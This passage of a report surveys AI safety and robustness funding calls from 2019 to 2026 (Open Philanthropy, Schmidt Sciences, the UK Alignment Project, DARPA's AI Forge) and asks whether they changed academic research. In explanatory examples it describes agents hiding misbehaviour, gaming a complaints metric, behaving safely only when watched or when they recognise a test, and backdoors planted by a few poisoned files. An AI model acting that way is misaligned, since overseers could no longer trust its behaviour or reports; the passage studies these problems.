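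### Do mistakes fade as models improve?

Open Philanthropy set mistakes aside because, it wrote, "we expect incompetent failures to resolve over time" as developers make their models more generally capable. It gave no figures for this prediction.

Some older evidence supports the prediction. Taori and colleagues found robustness gains from more training data, and Open Philanthropy observed in 2021 that larger models usually coped better with distribution shift. Developers also have a commercial reason to fix mistakes, because customers notice when a chatbot invents a refund policy. But customers may never notice when an agent hides its misbehavior, and a more capable agent would hide it better.

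In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues doubted a similar idea, that more data alone would enable systems to handle rare, extreme events. Waymo's trouble with flooded streets in November 2026 fits their view. One incident can't show whether such failures are becoming rarer, but Waymo had the money and a strong incentive to prevent this one.

Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026), the research agenda for another philanthropic call, is also less optimistic that progress will happen on its own. Schmidt Sciences wrote that existing alignment methods often shape only a model's surface behavior and fail in new situations, and it asked for ways to estimate failures so rare that they might never appear in a test. The agenda reflects a judgment about where research is needed and doesn't measure how quickly mistakes are disappearing. But in deciding what to fund a year after Open Philanthropy,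 Schmidt Sciences chose not to leave mistakes to the developers.

Even if each decision becomes more reliable, the total harm from mistakes need not fall. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake with probability $p$ at each step, the steps are independent, and it can't recover from a mistake. The chance that it completes a task of $k$ steps is:

$$(1-p)^k$$

With a 1% chance of error per step, an agent completes a 20-step task about 82% of the time. If developers cut the error rate to 0.1% and then give the agent 200-step tasks, it still succeeds about 82% of the time. Capable agents can often notice and correct their errors, so these figures are too pessimistic about any particular agent. But people tend to give better systems longer and more important work, so a falling error rate does not guarantee fewer accidents.

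The same misunderstanding may also lead to either kind of failure, depending on how capable the agent is. Suppose a company asks an agent to reduce complaints, and the agent takes this to mean the number of complaints on file. A weak agent might try to hide a few and corrupt the database, which looks like a blunder. A capable agent might quietly remove the complaint form from the website. Open Philanthropy's rule would cover the second case but perhaps not the first. Schmidt Sciences asked whether a better internal model of the world would make a system more robust or mainly better at getting around constraints.

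The prediction seems most reasonable for the large language models Open Philanthropy was concerned with, since a few rich companies are improving them quickly. It is weaker for the robots and power systems in the NSF program, whose builders may use small, specialized models that do not automatically benefit when chatbots get better.

### More money and very few grantmakers

Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving later in 2025. Its job advertisement *Senior Program Associate/Associate Program Officer/Senior Program Officer, Technical AI Safety* (2025) put its technical safety grants at $40 million in 2024 and more than $130 million expected in 2025. *Coefficient Giving*, a page by MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, later gave the 2025 figure as over $150 million. These totals include projects funded through the call and general support for organizations such as FAR.AI and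 Redwood Research.

Three people were responsible for investigating these grants. Coefficient Giving said it often had to triage proposals aggressively, and that with more staff it might reopen the call periodically or keep it open permanently.

One of the three, Jake Mendel, wrote in *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* (Mendel, 2025) that he spent most of his time trying to get better proposals, by writing calls, pitching research ideas and steering applicants toward more ambitious plans. After several conversations, a researcher who had asked him for $10,000 of computing received a $1 million grant shared with a colleague. The two went on to found a company that works on proving software correct. The grantmakers' influence therefore went well beyond the published eligibility rules.

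In a comment on the post, another grantmaker said that many of the researchers Mendel had funded would not otherwise have worked on AI safety. That would be evidence that the funding redirected researchers to the field, though the team was recruiting at the time and had reason to emphasize its influence.

Some of the money still went to work on resisting attacks. According to FAR.AI's *Grantmaking*, Open Philanthropy gave the nonprofit $12 million to distribute to researchers nominated by experts. Florian Tramèr received funding for a project on data poisoning, prompt injection, model stealing and other topics. Another recipient planned to make alignment more secure against jailbreaks and fine-tuning, which is further training that can remove a model's safeguards.

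### When a change in conditions reveals the wrong goal

Schmidt Sciences, which had funded the SafeBench prizes, combined distribution shift and misalignment in its 2026 call. It defined a "goal" as whatever a system reliably steers toward across contexts, as shown by its behavior under pressure or in new conditions, so researchers don't have to settle whether the system has anything like an intention. Schmidt Sciences thought goal-like behavior might come from real planning or shallow habits, and wanted researchers to work out which.

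It described two ways in which training can go wrong, and the self-driving car from earlier can illustrate both. Misspecification means that the stated objective leaves out something people wanted. The car's developers rewarded prompt arrivals and few complaints, and forgot the speed limit. Underspecification means that several solutions satisfy the objective during training. Suppose the developers add a penalty for speeding, but in every training trip the passenger is awake. A car that always obeys the limit, $f_1$, and a car that obeys only when someone is watching, $f_2$, then get the same score on the training trips $P$. They differ on later trips $Q$, in which some passengers fall asleep:

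$$\mathbb{E}_{P}[L(f_1)]=\mathbb{E}_{P}[L(f_2)],\qquad \mathbb{E}_{Q}[L(f_1)]<\mathbb{E}_{Q}[L(f_2)]$$

The training data can't favor the first car over the second, so the choice depends on the training method's own tendencies, which researchers call inductive biases. The second car already had its bad habit, but the habit stayed hidden until distribution shift made the car drive dangerously.

The same formula would describe a car that sees badly at night, if its passengers mostly sleep at night. Schmidt Sciences therefore asked what distinguishes the pursuit of an unintended goal from "error, confusion, or brittle generalization". To tell the two kinds of car apart, a researcher could cover the cabin camera in daylight. The car with poor night vision would drive normally, while the one pursuing an unintended goal might speed up and still steer expertly around obstacles. Language models are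 harder to test this way because researchers don't usually know which change in conditions matters.

This approach let Schmidt Sciences keep robustness under distribution shift in scope, along with poor evaluations, loss of oversight and the risks of interacting agents. A specialist in distribution shift could apply without claiming that every failure involves a goal. But the call was for research on frontier AI, the most capable models, so a method for recognizing road signs in snow would have been a poor fit.

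Schmidt Sciences (2026) offered grants of up to $1 million, or of $1 million to $5 million and possibly more, for projects of one to three years. It was most interested in the larger grants and would give priority to projects that were clearly a main focus for the lead researcher, which makes it harder to relabel a side project as safety work. Reviewers would also look for a plausible argument that the work would meaningfully reduce risks from frontier systems, much as Open Philanthropy had in 2021.

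Two years after SafeBench offered prizes for new benchmarks, Schmidt Sciences warned that benchmark proposals often fail because applicants don't show that the test measures what it is supposed to measure, or that scores will still be meaningful once developers train models to raise them.

Proposals were due on May 17, 2026, with decisions promised for the summer. Schmidt Sciences' home page, *Bold science, deep and continuous collaborations*, lists news through October 28 but does not include any winners. Awards from the previous year were mostly smaller. Aylin Caliskan of the University of Washington received $300,000 to study when language models reason toward a conclusion they favor, according to Tech Policy Lab's *Co-Director receives Schmidt Sciences award* (2026). Her subject falls between the two kinds of failure, since a biased chain of reasoning is neither a simple mistake nor clear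 pursuit of a goal. TDAI's *Event Recap* mentions $500,000 for Sun and two colleagues at Ohio State to study AI safety. It also lists a separate 2026 Schmidt Sciences call, with grants of $300,000 to $1 million, for methods that detect and steer deceptive behavior in language models.

### A government call about alignment

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, opened the Alignment Project on July 30, 2025. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* (2025) limits the fund to ways of reducing safety and security risks from misaligned systems, a restriction NSF did not impose in 2023. Applicants could work on designing AI that does not attempt dangerous actions, or on stopping such actions when a system attempts them.

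The institute invited people from many fields, including those "who may have never considered this topic before". More than 800 applications arrived from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, fewer than one in thirteen, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The UK government announced the awards on February 20, 2026, in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, which reported winners from eight countries.

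The fund grew from £15 million to £27 million as more partners joined. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and the other partners included Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Schmidt Sciences. *The Alignment Project*, from the UK AI Security Institute, puts the first round's awards at over £27 million, which is roughly £450,000 per project.

According to the institute, LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building an AI system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow. The institute also described work by the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who are applying the theory of incentives and information to AI. They are studying, for example, what an AI system should remember and what it should deliberately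 forget.

Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing an optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a model's settings during training. With current optimizers, developers can't easily predict which of many possible solutions training will reach. The new optimizer, which Silverstein had already helped develop, follows a known probability distribution. The project might help developers learn to steer training toward aligned solutions.

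In all three cases, the researchers brought ideas or tools they already had. The call may have given the economists and the Stanford team a new problem to apply them to, which is more than relabeling if their experiments or models change as a result. The Stanford project also tests whether the optimizer improves performance, which could be useful to AI developers whether or not the optimizer makes models safer.

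The institute promised a second round for the summer of 2026. It later said it was unlikely to run a similar program that year, though it expected to offer other academic grants.

### A smaller call from a company

On August 24, 2026, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab offered researchers up to $50,000 each in credits for Tinker, its service for fine-tuning models. The company had just released open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, and it wanted safety research on such models. Its call, *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), lists robustness and misalignment topics together, including reward hacking, safeguards that survive later training, and why training a model on a narrow harmful task sometimes makes it misbehave much more widely.

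Someone might retrain a model to remove its safeguards deliberately, but a hospital that retrains it on medical records could weaken them by accident. Thinking Machines Lab wanted methods that work in both cases.

Thinking Machines Lab set a September 25 deadline for its *Safety Research Grants* and promised to review proposals within a week. Applicants had to send a one-page summary, and successful ones would get access to models and support for up to six months. A lab that already has staff could run an experiment with this, but model credits can't pay a student's salary.

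## US government calls tie robustness to national security, 2025 and 2026

US agencies increasingly cited military need to justify research on robust AI, while philanthropies and the UK institute turned toward misalignment. NSF had funded work on robots, cars and power systems under Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. In 2026 it joined a DARPA program for national security.

### Testing military systems

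DARPA's GARD had funded basic research and excluded military systems and data. In March 2025, the agency opened SABER, which pays teams to assess AI in the armed forces' autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft under hostile conditions. The teams do this by red teaming, or acting as the enemy.

In DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), program manager Nathaniel Bastian, an Army lieutenant colonel, explained that SABER was needed because researchers had mostly demonstrated attacks in laboratories, where they controlled the data and could look inside the AI. DARPA concluded on its *SABER* program page that the security risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown". This conclusion is notable because it came a year after GARD ended, though GARD's rules had made it likely.

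Wang and colleagues found that published attacks on traffic sign recognition mostly failed against commercial cars. Military systems might also be sturdier than laboratory results suggest, or they might have weaknesses that nobody has looked for. SABER runs for 24 months and took proposals until May 2025, so it cannot have finished by the end of 2026.

### The AI Action Plan

On July 23, 2025, the White House released its AI Action Plan, a list of recommendations to federal agencies. One heading, in the part about accelerating innovation, reads "Invest in AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness Breakthroughs". According to AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an archived copy of the text, the White House made three recommendations under it:

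- DARPA should lead a technology program on the three subjects with NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that had been called the US AI Safety Institute until the month before.
- The next national plan for AI research should give the three subjects priority.
- Several agencies should organize a hackathon in which academics test AI systems for transparency, effectiveness, control over their use, and security flaws.

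The White House argued that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes the model's behavior hard to predict. It argued that this unpredictability makes models hard to use in defense and other areas where lives are at stake, and that research on the problem would let the United States use AI more fully in national security.

Open Philanthropy gave a different reason in 2021, when it feared that capable AI systems would take control from people. The Action Plan presents an unpredictable model mainly as a missed opportunity, because the Pentagon can't use it.

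The argument also supports interpretability better than it supports adversarial robustness. If a program detects stop signs by counting red pixels, anyone can understand it and predict its output exactly, but it is easy to fool with red paint. The White House gave no separate reason in this passage for studying attacks.

The plan is not an executive order, and agencies did not have to follow it. Breaking Defense's *How the Pentagon plays into Trump’s sprawling artificial intelligence ‘Action Plan’* counted about 19 recommendations that named the Defense Department and singled out the DARPA program as particularly interesting.

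### AI Forge

DARPA and NSF announced the AI Forge program on June 1, 2026. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) calls for AI that is more reliable and predictable when the stakes are high, understandable to its operators, and secure in contested environments. NSF published nearly the same announcement. Neither announcement uses the word "safety", which was in the title of NSF's 2023 program.

The agencies justified the spending by saying that companies neglect many AI problems important to national security because solving them has no immediate commercial payoff. This is less convincing for the problem of strangers manipulating AI agents, because companies that sell agents already have good reason to prevent it, as Microsoft's contest on prompt injection suggests. They have less reason to make an agent work across several levels of classified data.

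DARPA drew up the research agenda after a January 2026 workshop with eight leading AI companies, which it did not name, and the chief AI officers of more than 15 military and intelligence agencies. It did not mention university researchers among the participants, although they were to do the research. The resulting report, *AI Forge*, contains 15 challenges, five in each of the three areas, and DARPA promised to revise them every six months.

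In interpretability, DARPA wanted explanations that people can test and act on. One challenge is to trace an AI agent's mistake to its source without seeing inside the model. For example, an agent that manages supplies might send fuel to the wrong base after 300 steps because it misread a message at step 12. Other challenges are to find the internal causes of a decision, produce explanations automatically, and follow an agent's planning and use of tools. The last is to find ways for people to check scientific results from AI systems that know more than they do.

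The control area covers ways to keep an AI system doing what its operators intend and to limit or correct it when it does not.

### What adversarial robustness now covers

DARPA defined adversarial robustness as a system's ability to keep its integrity and intended performance "under deliberate attack from a thinking adversary". As in GARD, robustness requires an attacker, but the systems and the attackers have both changed:

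| | GARD, 2019 | AI Forge, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems to defend | Models that process images, sound or video | Large general-purpose models, agents, groups of agents, and models that keep learning in use |
| Attacker | Alters inputs or training data | Also probes a live system over many steps, and may be an AI |
| Leaks of sensitive data | Out of scope | In scope, under control |
| Military use | Systems and data out of scope | The purpose of the program |
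| Measuring success | Two scores with numerical targets | Devising credible measures is itself a challenge |

The last row suggests that DARPA had become less confident about measurement. In 2019 it set targets to two decimal places for defenses that did not yet exist. In 2026 it was asking universities for benchmarks credible enough to help officials decide whether to certify a system.

DARPA also changed its approach to poisoned training data. It now says that probably nobody can guarantee the integrity of the data behind models trained on much of the internet, and that a very small, fixed number of doctored files can be enough to plant a backdoor. It therefore asked for ways to limit the damage from doctored files that go undetected.

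Voting shows what such a limit could look like. Suppose developers divide their training files into 100 groups, train a separate sign classifier on each group, and let the classifiers vote. A doctored file can corrupt only the classifier trained on its own group. If the winning answer gets $v_1$ votes and the runner-up gets $v_2$, then $r$ doctored files cannot change the result as long as

$$r<\frac{v_1-v_2}{2}$$

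If 70 classifiers output "stop" and 30 output "speed limit", an attacker who plants 19 files cannot change the result, but one who plants 20 might force a tie. This guarantee holds however the attacker designs the files. But each classifier learns from only 1% of the data, which would badly weaken a large language model, and an attacker on the open internet could plant far more than 20 files. DARPA left it to applicants to find a better defense.

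Another challenge concerns models that keep learning after they enter service, a subject DARPA had taken up in Assured Autonomy. AI Forge treats such learning as a target for attackers. For example, a self-driving car should learn from the way the first snow of winter changes its camera images, but not from slightly altered signs that an enemy might place along its route for months. Researchers have to find a way to distinguish natural changes from deliberate ones.

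This is the only place in the robustness area where distribution shift without an attacker appears, and it is described as something not to confuse with an attack. DARPA also takes the position that the benefits of systems that learn in the field "outweigh the risks", so a researcher who thinks the military should not use them could hardly say so in a proposal.

The challenge on groups of agents was similarly limited to enemy attacks. DARPA wanted groups that keep working when an enemy has taken over some of their members. Participants in the NSF program's 2025 workshop had also worried that an honest but mistaken agent could persuade the others.

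### Does any challenge concern a system's own goals?

Several US government calls tie robustness to national security, mostly in the control area. DARPA wrote that many AI failures are "failures of intent" and gave two causes, one of which is goal misspecification, the faulty training objective that Schmidt Sciences also described.

The other is goal misgeneralization, which DARPA described as a learned capability that works in training and then "fails catastrophically" in a new situation. In 2021, Open Philanthropy used the term "competent misgeneralization" for systems that keep their skill but pursue the wrong goal, like the car that speeds when its passenger falls asleep. DARPA's wording is a much better fit for a system that loses its skill, like a car that cannot see in snow.

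The difference affects which remedy would work. For this challenge, DARPA emphasized models that detect their own uncertainty and stop to ask for guidance. That could help when a car cannot make out a sign, but it would not help with the speeding car, because its model isn't uncertain.

DARPA came closer to addressing misalignment in two other control challenges. It told researchers working on containment to assume that an agent might be untrustworthy because its "learned goals diverge from operator intent". It asked researchers working on evaluation to probe for deception and for goals that drift over time, to deal with agents that behave differently because they recognize a test, and to estimate the risk of rare, catastrophic failures. DARPA therefore placed tail risk under control in AI Forge, not under robustness.

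This is far more attention than NSF gave misalignment in 2023. But DARPA judged a system's goals by what its operator intends, so a system that faithfully carries out a reckless order would pass. Draper had set the same limit on GARD.

### Who joined, and what has happened since

DARPA first asked universities to describe their abilities. Its request for information, *AI Forge Program* (2026), gave them three weeks to reply and allowed one response per university, approved by a senior official such as the provost. Individual professors could not respond. The agency planned several projects a year, each lasting up to a year and costing $750,000 to $3 million "or higher".

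DARPA received nearly 130 responses. In late August 2026, *About AI Forge*, on the program website run by GovSignals, listed 129 participating institutions. They include Maryland, Southern California and the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, which had all held GARD awards, and 12 of the 15 universities in the first round of the NSF program. Stanford and Princeton are not on the list. Joining does not commit a university to any research, so the list shows little more than interest.

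GovSignals also listed 13 government sponsors, all of them military or intelligence bodies except NSF and CAISI. It named no AI companies, although the program is supposed to bring them together with universities. DARPA was still trying to attract companies, telling them that AI Forge could "expand national security credibility" and give them access to top university talent.

Riverside Research, which administers the forum, collects proposals and passes them to a governing council. The council invites some teams to present at a "pitch day" and then picks the winners, who become Riverside's subcontractors. In the first cycle, a project could cost at most $1.5 million, half the upper figure in DARPA's request, with cloud computing paid for separately. A winner could receive roughly twice as much per year as Maryland did from its GARD award, which was about $700,000 a year but lasted more than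 four years. A doctoral student hired for an AI Forge project would need other funding after 12 months.

The rules also limit each university to one five-page abstract per cycle, on one challenge. If a university sends several, the reviewers read only the first valid one. A university with strong groups in both robustness and interpretability therefore has to hold an internal competition or let the first group to email a valid abstract represent it.

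Only US universities and military academies can lead AI Forge projects, and lead researchers must be US citizens or permanent residents. Other foreign researchers can take part with government approval, whereas GARD had been open to foreign organizations. But AI Forge projects count as fundamental research, and teams are expected to release their results under permissive open-source licenses, so people outside the US should be able to use them.

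By late August, the first cycle had closed to applicants, according to GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum*, and GovSignals listed no active projects. In late November, GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* still gave October 23 as the date the next schedule would appear. No award seems to have become public by early December 2026, more than 16 months after the White House recommended the program.

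DARPA did revise the agenda. The second cycle has nine challenges in four areas:

| Area | Cycle 1 | Cycle 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 5 | 2 |
| Control | 5 | 3 |
| Adversarial robustness | 5 | 2 |
| Assurance | – | 2 |

Robustness's share of the challenges fell from a third to two-ninths, while control's share stayed at a third. One of the new control challenges is about AI systems that do research and run experiments on their own. The assurance area covers checking AI-generated science and justifying continued trust in a system as conditions change. DARPA had pursued the latter for vehicles in its Assured Autonomy program. DARPA has not said how it will divide the funds, so robustness will not necessarily receive less money.

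Some sponsors have also changed their names. An executive order of September 29, 2026, directed agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as NSF's *Super Intelligence* explains. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The Pentagon's AI office, which had received some of GARD's tools, became the Super Intelligence Office. *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the new term does not alter existing AI regulations and that the office said its calls for proposals would continue. The office also removed most of its officials' names from its website, which makes it harder for outsiders to find out who is responsible for what.

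### Should safety research be sold as national security?

Some people who work on AI safety welcomed the security framing because it brings money and attention. In June 2025, six weeks before the Action Plan, *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* (Kraprayoon, 2025) proposed research on understanding AI's emergent behavior, on securing AI hardware, and on a world with many advanced agents. It presented this research as a way to give businesses and governments confidence in AI and to win worldwide adoption of American technology. A funder could accept this case without holding any view about AI taking over.

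*Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, also welcomed the plan, placing the investment in interpretability, control and robustness "at the heart" of it and describing many of its provisions as part of an emerging bipartisan consensus. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a post on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, called the program's work a crucial step toward getting alignment research into government and military use.

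The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, published its researchers' reactions to the plan, including the closest thing to an opposing view. Oliver Guest and Joe O'Brien wrote that the plan's focus on winning a race with China "downplays" the danger of powerful AI systems outside human control. They thought the two countries might need to agree on shared limits, such as keeping AI systems reasoning in human language, which people can read and check.

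Guest and O'Brien objected to the race, though, not to the research. O'Brien called the proposed DARPA program "great to see" and hoped it would cover subjects that industry neglects, such as interactions among many agents. AI Forge later included that subject, but only where an attacker has compromised some of the agents.

The case for the security framing rests partly on the topics the government kept. In the same Action Plan, the White House told the Commerce Department to delete references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the government's AI risk guidelines. It kept interpretability and control, and DARPA then added misaligned goals to the agenda. Researchers who study deceptive agents therefore have a federal program to apply to. People who study the deleted subjects could see the same evidence as proof that the government has narrowed its idea of AI risk.

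Tying robustness to national security has so far brought in less money than supporters might have hoped. DARPA has not given a total budget, but six projects a year at $1.5 million each would cost $9 million, slightly less than the $10 million a year that NSF planned for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. Jenny Marron of IAPS warned in 2025 that the executive orders issued with the plan dealt only with promoting AI, and that agencies with smaller budgets and staffs would have to make choices.

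Research on civilian systems that fail without an attacker loses the most. The NSF program apparently funded robots that help older people live at home and a study of how people change in response to an algorithm's decisions. Neither topic fits easily among the AI Forge challenges, and few philanthropic calls would support them, since Open Philanthropy largely excluded ordinary mistakes and Schmidt Sciences limited its call to frontier AI.

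Researchers can still propose such projects to other NSF programs, and NSF says it invests more than $700 million a year in AI. The projects would have to compete as robotics or social science, because NSF has not replaced the program that funded them as safety research.

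## Did the calls change what academics studied?

Funders revised their definitions of safety several times between 2019 and 2026, but a new definition affects research only if academics respond to it. Suppose a lab that proves things about how drones behave in wind applies to NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (SLES) program. The grant could have three effects:

- **Selection.** The lab wins money for the research it was already doing and does more of it.
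- **Redirection.** The lab takes up a subject it would otherwise have left alone, such as drones whose learned controllers fail in rare events.
- **Relabeling.** The lab describes its old project as "resilience to tail risks" and runs the same experiments.

One grant can do all three. Selection also helps, since a lab with two more students will usually get more done, but it doesn't bring new people or subjects into the field.

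### How to tell the effects apart

The obvious test is to compare a lab's papers from before and after its award. If the money redirected the lab, its methods and experiments should move toward the topics in the call and stay there after the funding ends. If the lab only relabeled its work, its abstracts will change but its experiments won't. If the call funded a lab that was already doing such work, the lab will publish more of the same.

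This test needs a comparison group, because whole fields change direction at once. Let $W$ be the share of the winners' papers that are on the funder's subject, and let $C$ be the same share for similar labs without the money. The effect of the call is roughly

$$(W_{\text{after}}-W_{\text{before}})-(C_{\text{after}}-C_{\text{before}})$$

If the share of work on robustness rose from 40% to 60% among the winners and from 30% to 45% among other labs, the call's estimated effect is 5 percentage points, not 20. The best comparison would be with applicants who narrowly missed an award, but funders don't usually name rejected applicants.

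Comparing a lab's work before and after an award can also mislead. In interviews for *How scientists interpret and address funding criteria*, some successful applicants said they had finished much of the research before proposing it, because reviewers wanted preliminary results. One said that "you practically have to have half the grant done" before getting the money. A lab that changed direction to win a grant could therefore look as if it had always worked on the subject. Losing applicants may have changed direction too, so comparing them with winners could understate the call's effect.

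*How Competition for Funding Impacts Scientific Practice* reports 18 comments from researchers in several countries and disciplines, saying that people fit their ideas, topics and methods to what they expect to win money. These people may be changing what they study or only how they describe it. Some researchers also described writing large proposals for the income and spending a small part of it on the basic research they cared about, so some of the money goes to work outside the call.

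### Six grantees, before and after

The table covers one recipient of DARPA's GARD funding, three of Open Philanthropy's 2021 robustness grantees and two researchers from the first SLES round. It lists prominent lines of work from about three years before and after each award.

| Grantee | Award | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom Goldstein, Maryland | GARD, December 2019 | Cheaper adversarial training, poisoned training data, limits on possible defenses | More on poisoned data, then a watermark for language models in January 2023 |
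| Zico Kolter, Carnegie Mellon | Open Philanthropy, May 2021 | Defenses with mathematical guarantees | More guaranteed defenses, then attacks on language models |
| Shibani Santurkar, Stanford | Open Philanthropy, August 2021 | Why image classifiers are vulnerable to attack | Whose opinions language models reflect |
| Ludwig Schmidt, Washington | Open Philanthropy, October 2021 | How image classifiers cope with new photographs | Large public datasets for training image models |
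| Sharon Li, Wisconsin | SLES, 2023 | Detecting unfamiliar inputs | Detecting unfamiliar inputs, and false statements by language models |
| Dung Hoang Tran, Nebraska | SLES, 2023 | Verifying neural networks | Verifying systems that contain neural networks |

All six were already working on something close to what their funder wanted. This is clearest with Open Philanthropy. In 2021 it gave robustness grants to Mądry, Schmidt and Dimitris Tsipras, three of the five people who wrote the 2017 paper whose formula for adversarial training DARPA used as a baseline.

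Kolter's work shows how hard the later changes are to interpret. Before his grant, he and Eric Wong published a way to prove that no small change to an image could fool a classifier, and he continued to work on such guarantees afterward. In 2023 he helped develop automated attacks that make chatbots answer requests they should refuse. A before-and-after comparison would show a large change of subject, but he was arguably still studying the worst an attacker can do, with a newer target.

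Schmidt's change follows more directly from his earlier findings. He co-authored the study by Taori and colleagues that favored larger and more varied training data, and then helped build such datasets. This is reasonable for a robustness researcher, though it conflicts with Hendrycks and Mazeika's rule about capabilities.

The two SLES researchers changed their work least. In 2022, the year before the call, Li was already working on learning from unlabeled data "in the wild", a phrase she used again in the title of her NSF project. Her later method for detecting false statements also learns from unlabeled data, in this case a language model's own answers. Tran had been using mathematical shapes called stars to track every output a network could produce from a range of inputs. With NSF's SLES funding, he extended this method to include probabilities and time in a language called probabilistic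 star temporal logic.

None of the six appears to have entered the field because of a call. But six people can't represent the roughly 50 teams that won money from these programs, and a lab's well-known papers may not reflect the rest of its work.

Funding acknowledgments also don't settle whether the calls changed what academics studied. Researchers typically acknowledge every funder that supported anyone on a paper. If four funders each counted the same paper as an output, it would be counted four times. Giving each funder a quarter of the credit would correct the total, but it would not show whether the paper would have existed with only three of them.

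### Counting safety papers

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown University project, uses a machine learning model to find AI safety articles in a large database. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 such articles from 2018 to 2023. The number published each year grew by 312% over that period, but AI safety still made up only about 2% of AI research.

Part of that growth came from the expansion of AI research as a whole, which more than doubled between 2017 and 2022, according to ETO's *The state of global AI research*. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* found that the number of safety articles grew by 315% over the same period, or a little more than fourfold. Safety's share of AI research therefore roughly doubled at most.

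These totals include far more than the work described in the funding calls, though they are often quoted as evidence that AI safety is booming. ETO deliberately used a very broad definition, and the prominent clusters it found include algorithmic fairness and gender bias as well as data poisoning and the detection of unfamiliar inputs. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* noted that people in the field disagree about whether to broaden the term this way. One estimate put the number of people working full time on technical AI safety in 2022 at about 300. They would each have had to write 25 articles a year to account for ETO's total.

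ETO's data by country offer a crude test of the calls, since DARPA and NSF paid mostly American universities. Between 2019 and 2024, ETO found these increases in safety articles:

| Country | Articles, 2019–2024 | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 66% |
| China | 6,772 | 365% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 139% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 119% |
| India | 2,327 | 1,481% |

US output grew more slowly than that of any other country in ETO's top ten, the opposite of what one would expect if American calls had driven the growth. The calls may still have had an effect, because US output started from a much higher base and might have grown even more slowly without them.

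The American figures are also odd. ETO's percentages imply about 12,000 US articles for 2017 to 2022 and about 13,500 for 2018 to 2023, but its newest total, for 2019 to 2024, is lower. If annual output was rising, the total should have gone up, because the newest window drops 2018 and adds 2024. Either ETO changed its data or its classifier between releases, or the count for the latest year is incomplete, so I wouldn't put much weight on differences between its releases.

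The calls probably had an effect too small to detect even with perfect counts of papers. If 50 funded teams had each written four additional papers in the same year, they would have added 200 papers, a tenth of the roughly 2,000 safety articles that US organizations published annually. The awards were spread over several years, so the effect in any one year would have been smaller.

### Adversarial examples before and after 2019

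Comparing the number of adversarial-example papers before and after the GARD call has a simpler problem. A growing field will produce more papers after any date you pick. ETO's 312% over five years works out at about 33% a year, and at that rate any three years will contain

$$1.33^3\approx 2.3$$

times as many papers as the three years before them, with or without a new funder. To credit GARD, one would have to show that growth accelerated after its teams started work, and accelerated more in the areas it paid for.

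The limited evidence suggests that the rapid growth in robustness research began before the funding. Before DARPA made the first GARD awards, Gilmer and colleagues had counted the papers on small input changes, and DARPA itself had described the area as crowded. Less than two years after those awards, Hendrycks and colleagues rated adversarial robustness the least neglected of the problems they listed. The money could therefore have added to the growth but not started it.

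A better test would track the subjects DARPA thought researchers were neglecting. If GARD redirected anyone, papers on physical attacks against audio systems should have become more common relative to papers on small changes to photographs. A count of all adversarial-example papers would hide such a change, because papers on photographs would far outnumber the rest.

### What peer-reviewed safety papers cover

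ETO counted articles by machine. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, read them. They searched two indexes of mostly peer-reviewed research, added papers by following citations from 11 influential works, and cut about 2,800 candidates down to 383. They then sorted these by the kind of risk each addressed. From most to least common, the categories were:

1. Noise and outliers
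2. Lack of monitoring
3. System misspecification
4. Lack of control enforcement, which includes goals that don't match human preferences
5. Unsafe exploration
6. Adversarial attacks
7. Non-stationary distributions, meaning conditions that change over time
8. Undesirable behavior, such as an AI system resisting correction

The largest category of peer-reviewed safety research, noise and outliers, is close to what DARPA excluded from GARD, the biggest robustness program of the period. Attacks, the subject DARPA funded, ranked sixth. This is evidence against the idea that GARD determined the topics of peer-reviewed safety research.

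Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review also doesn't show that most safety research was about robustness long before funders said so. They searched for papers containing words that begin with "safe", "robust" or "align", which guaranteed that they would find many robustness papers. "Robust" is an old term in statistics for methods that tolerate bad data, and one group of papers they found is about keeping older kinds of model, support vector machines and random forests, accurate when the data are noisy. They excluded papers that gave no safety motivation, but some of the researchers may never have thought of themselves as part of AI safety. The label may have come from reviewers years later, rather than from funders or applicants.

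A wide search suited Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's aim of showing that safety research is broader than the study of existential risk. Their review is less useful for measuring the effect of funding, because it leaves out most preprints, where much machine learning research first appears, and doesn't record who paid for the papers. Their search ended on November 1, 2023, too early to include the results of SLES. They did find that publications had been increasing since 2016, three years before the GARD call.

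### Scores that rise with capability

Some research might deserve the safety label less than its abstract suggests. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested whether popular safety benchmarks measure anything besides how capable a model is. It scored the capability of 26 chat models using 12 ordinary tests, including mathematics, medical questions and common sense. The score was the weighted combination of test results that best captured how the models differed, and it accounted for about 71% of the variation.

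Then they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how well the two rankings matched. For $n$ models without ties, if $d$ is the difference between a model's two ranks, the Spearman correlation is

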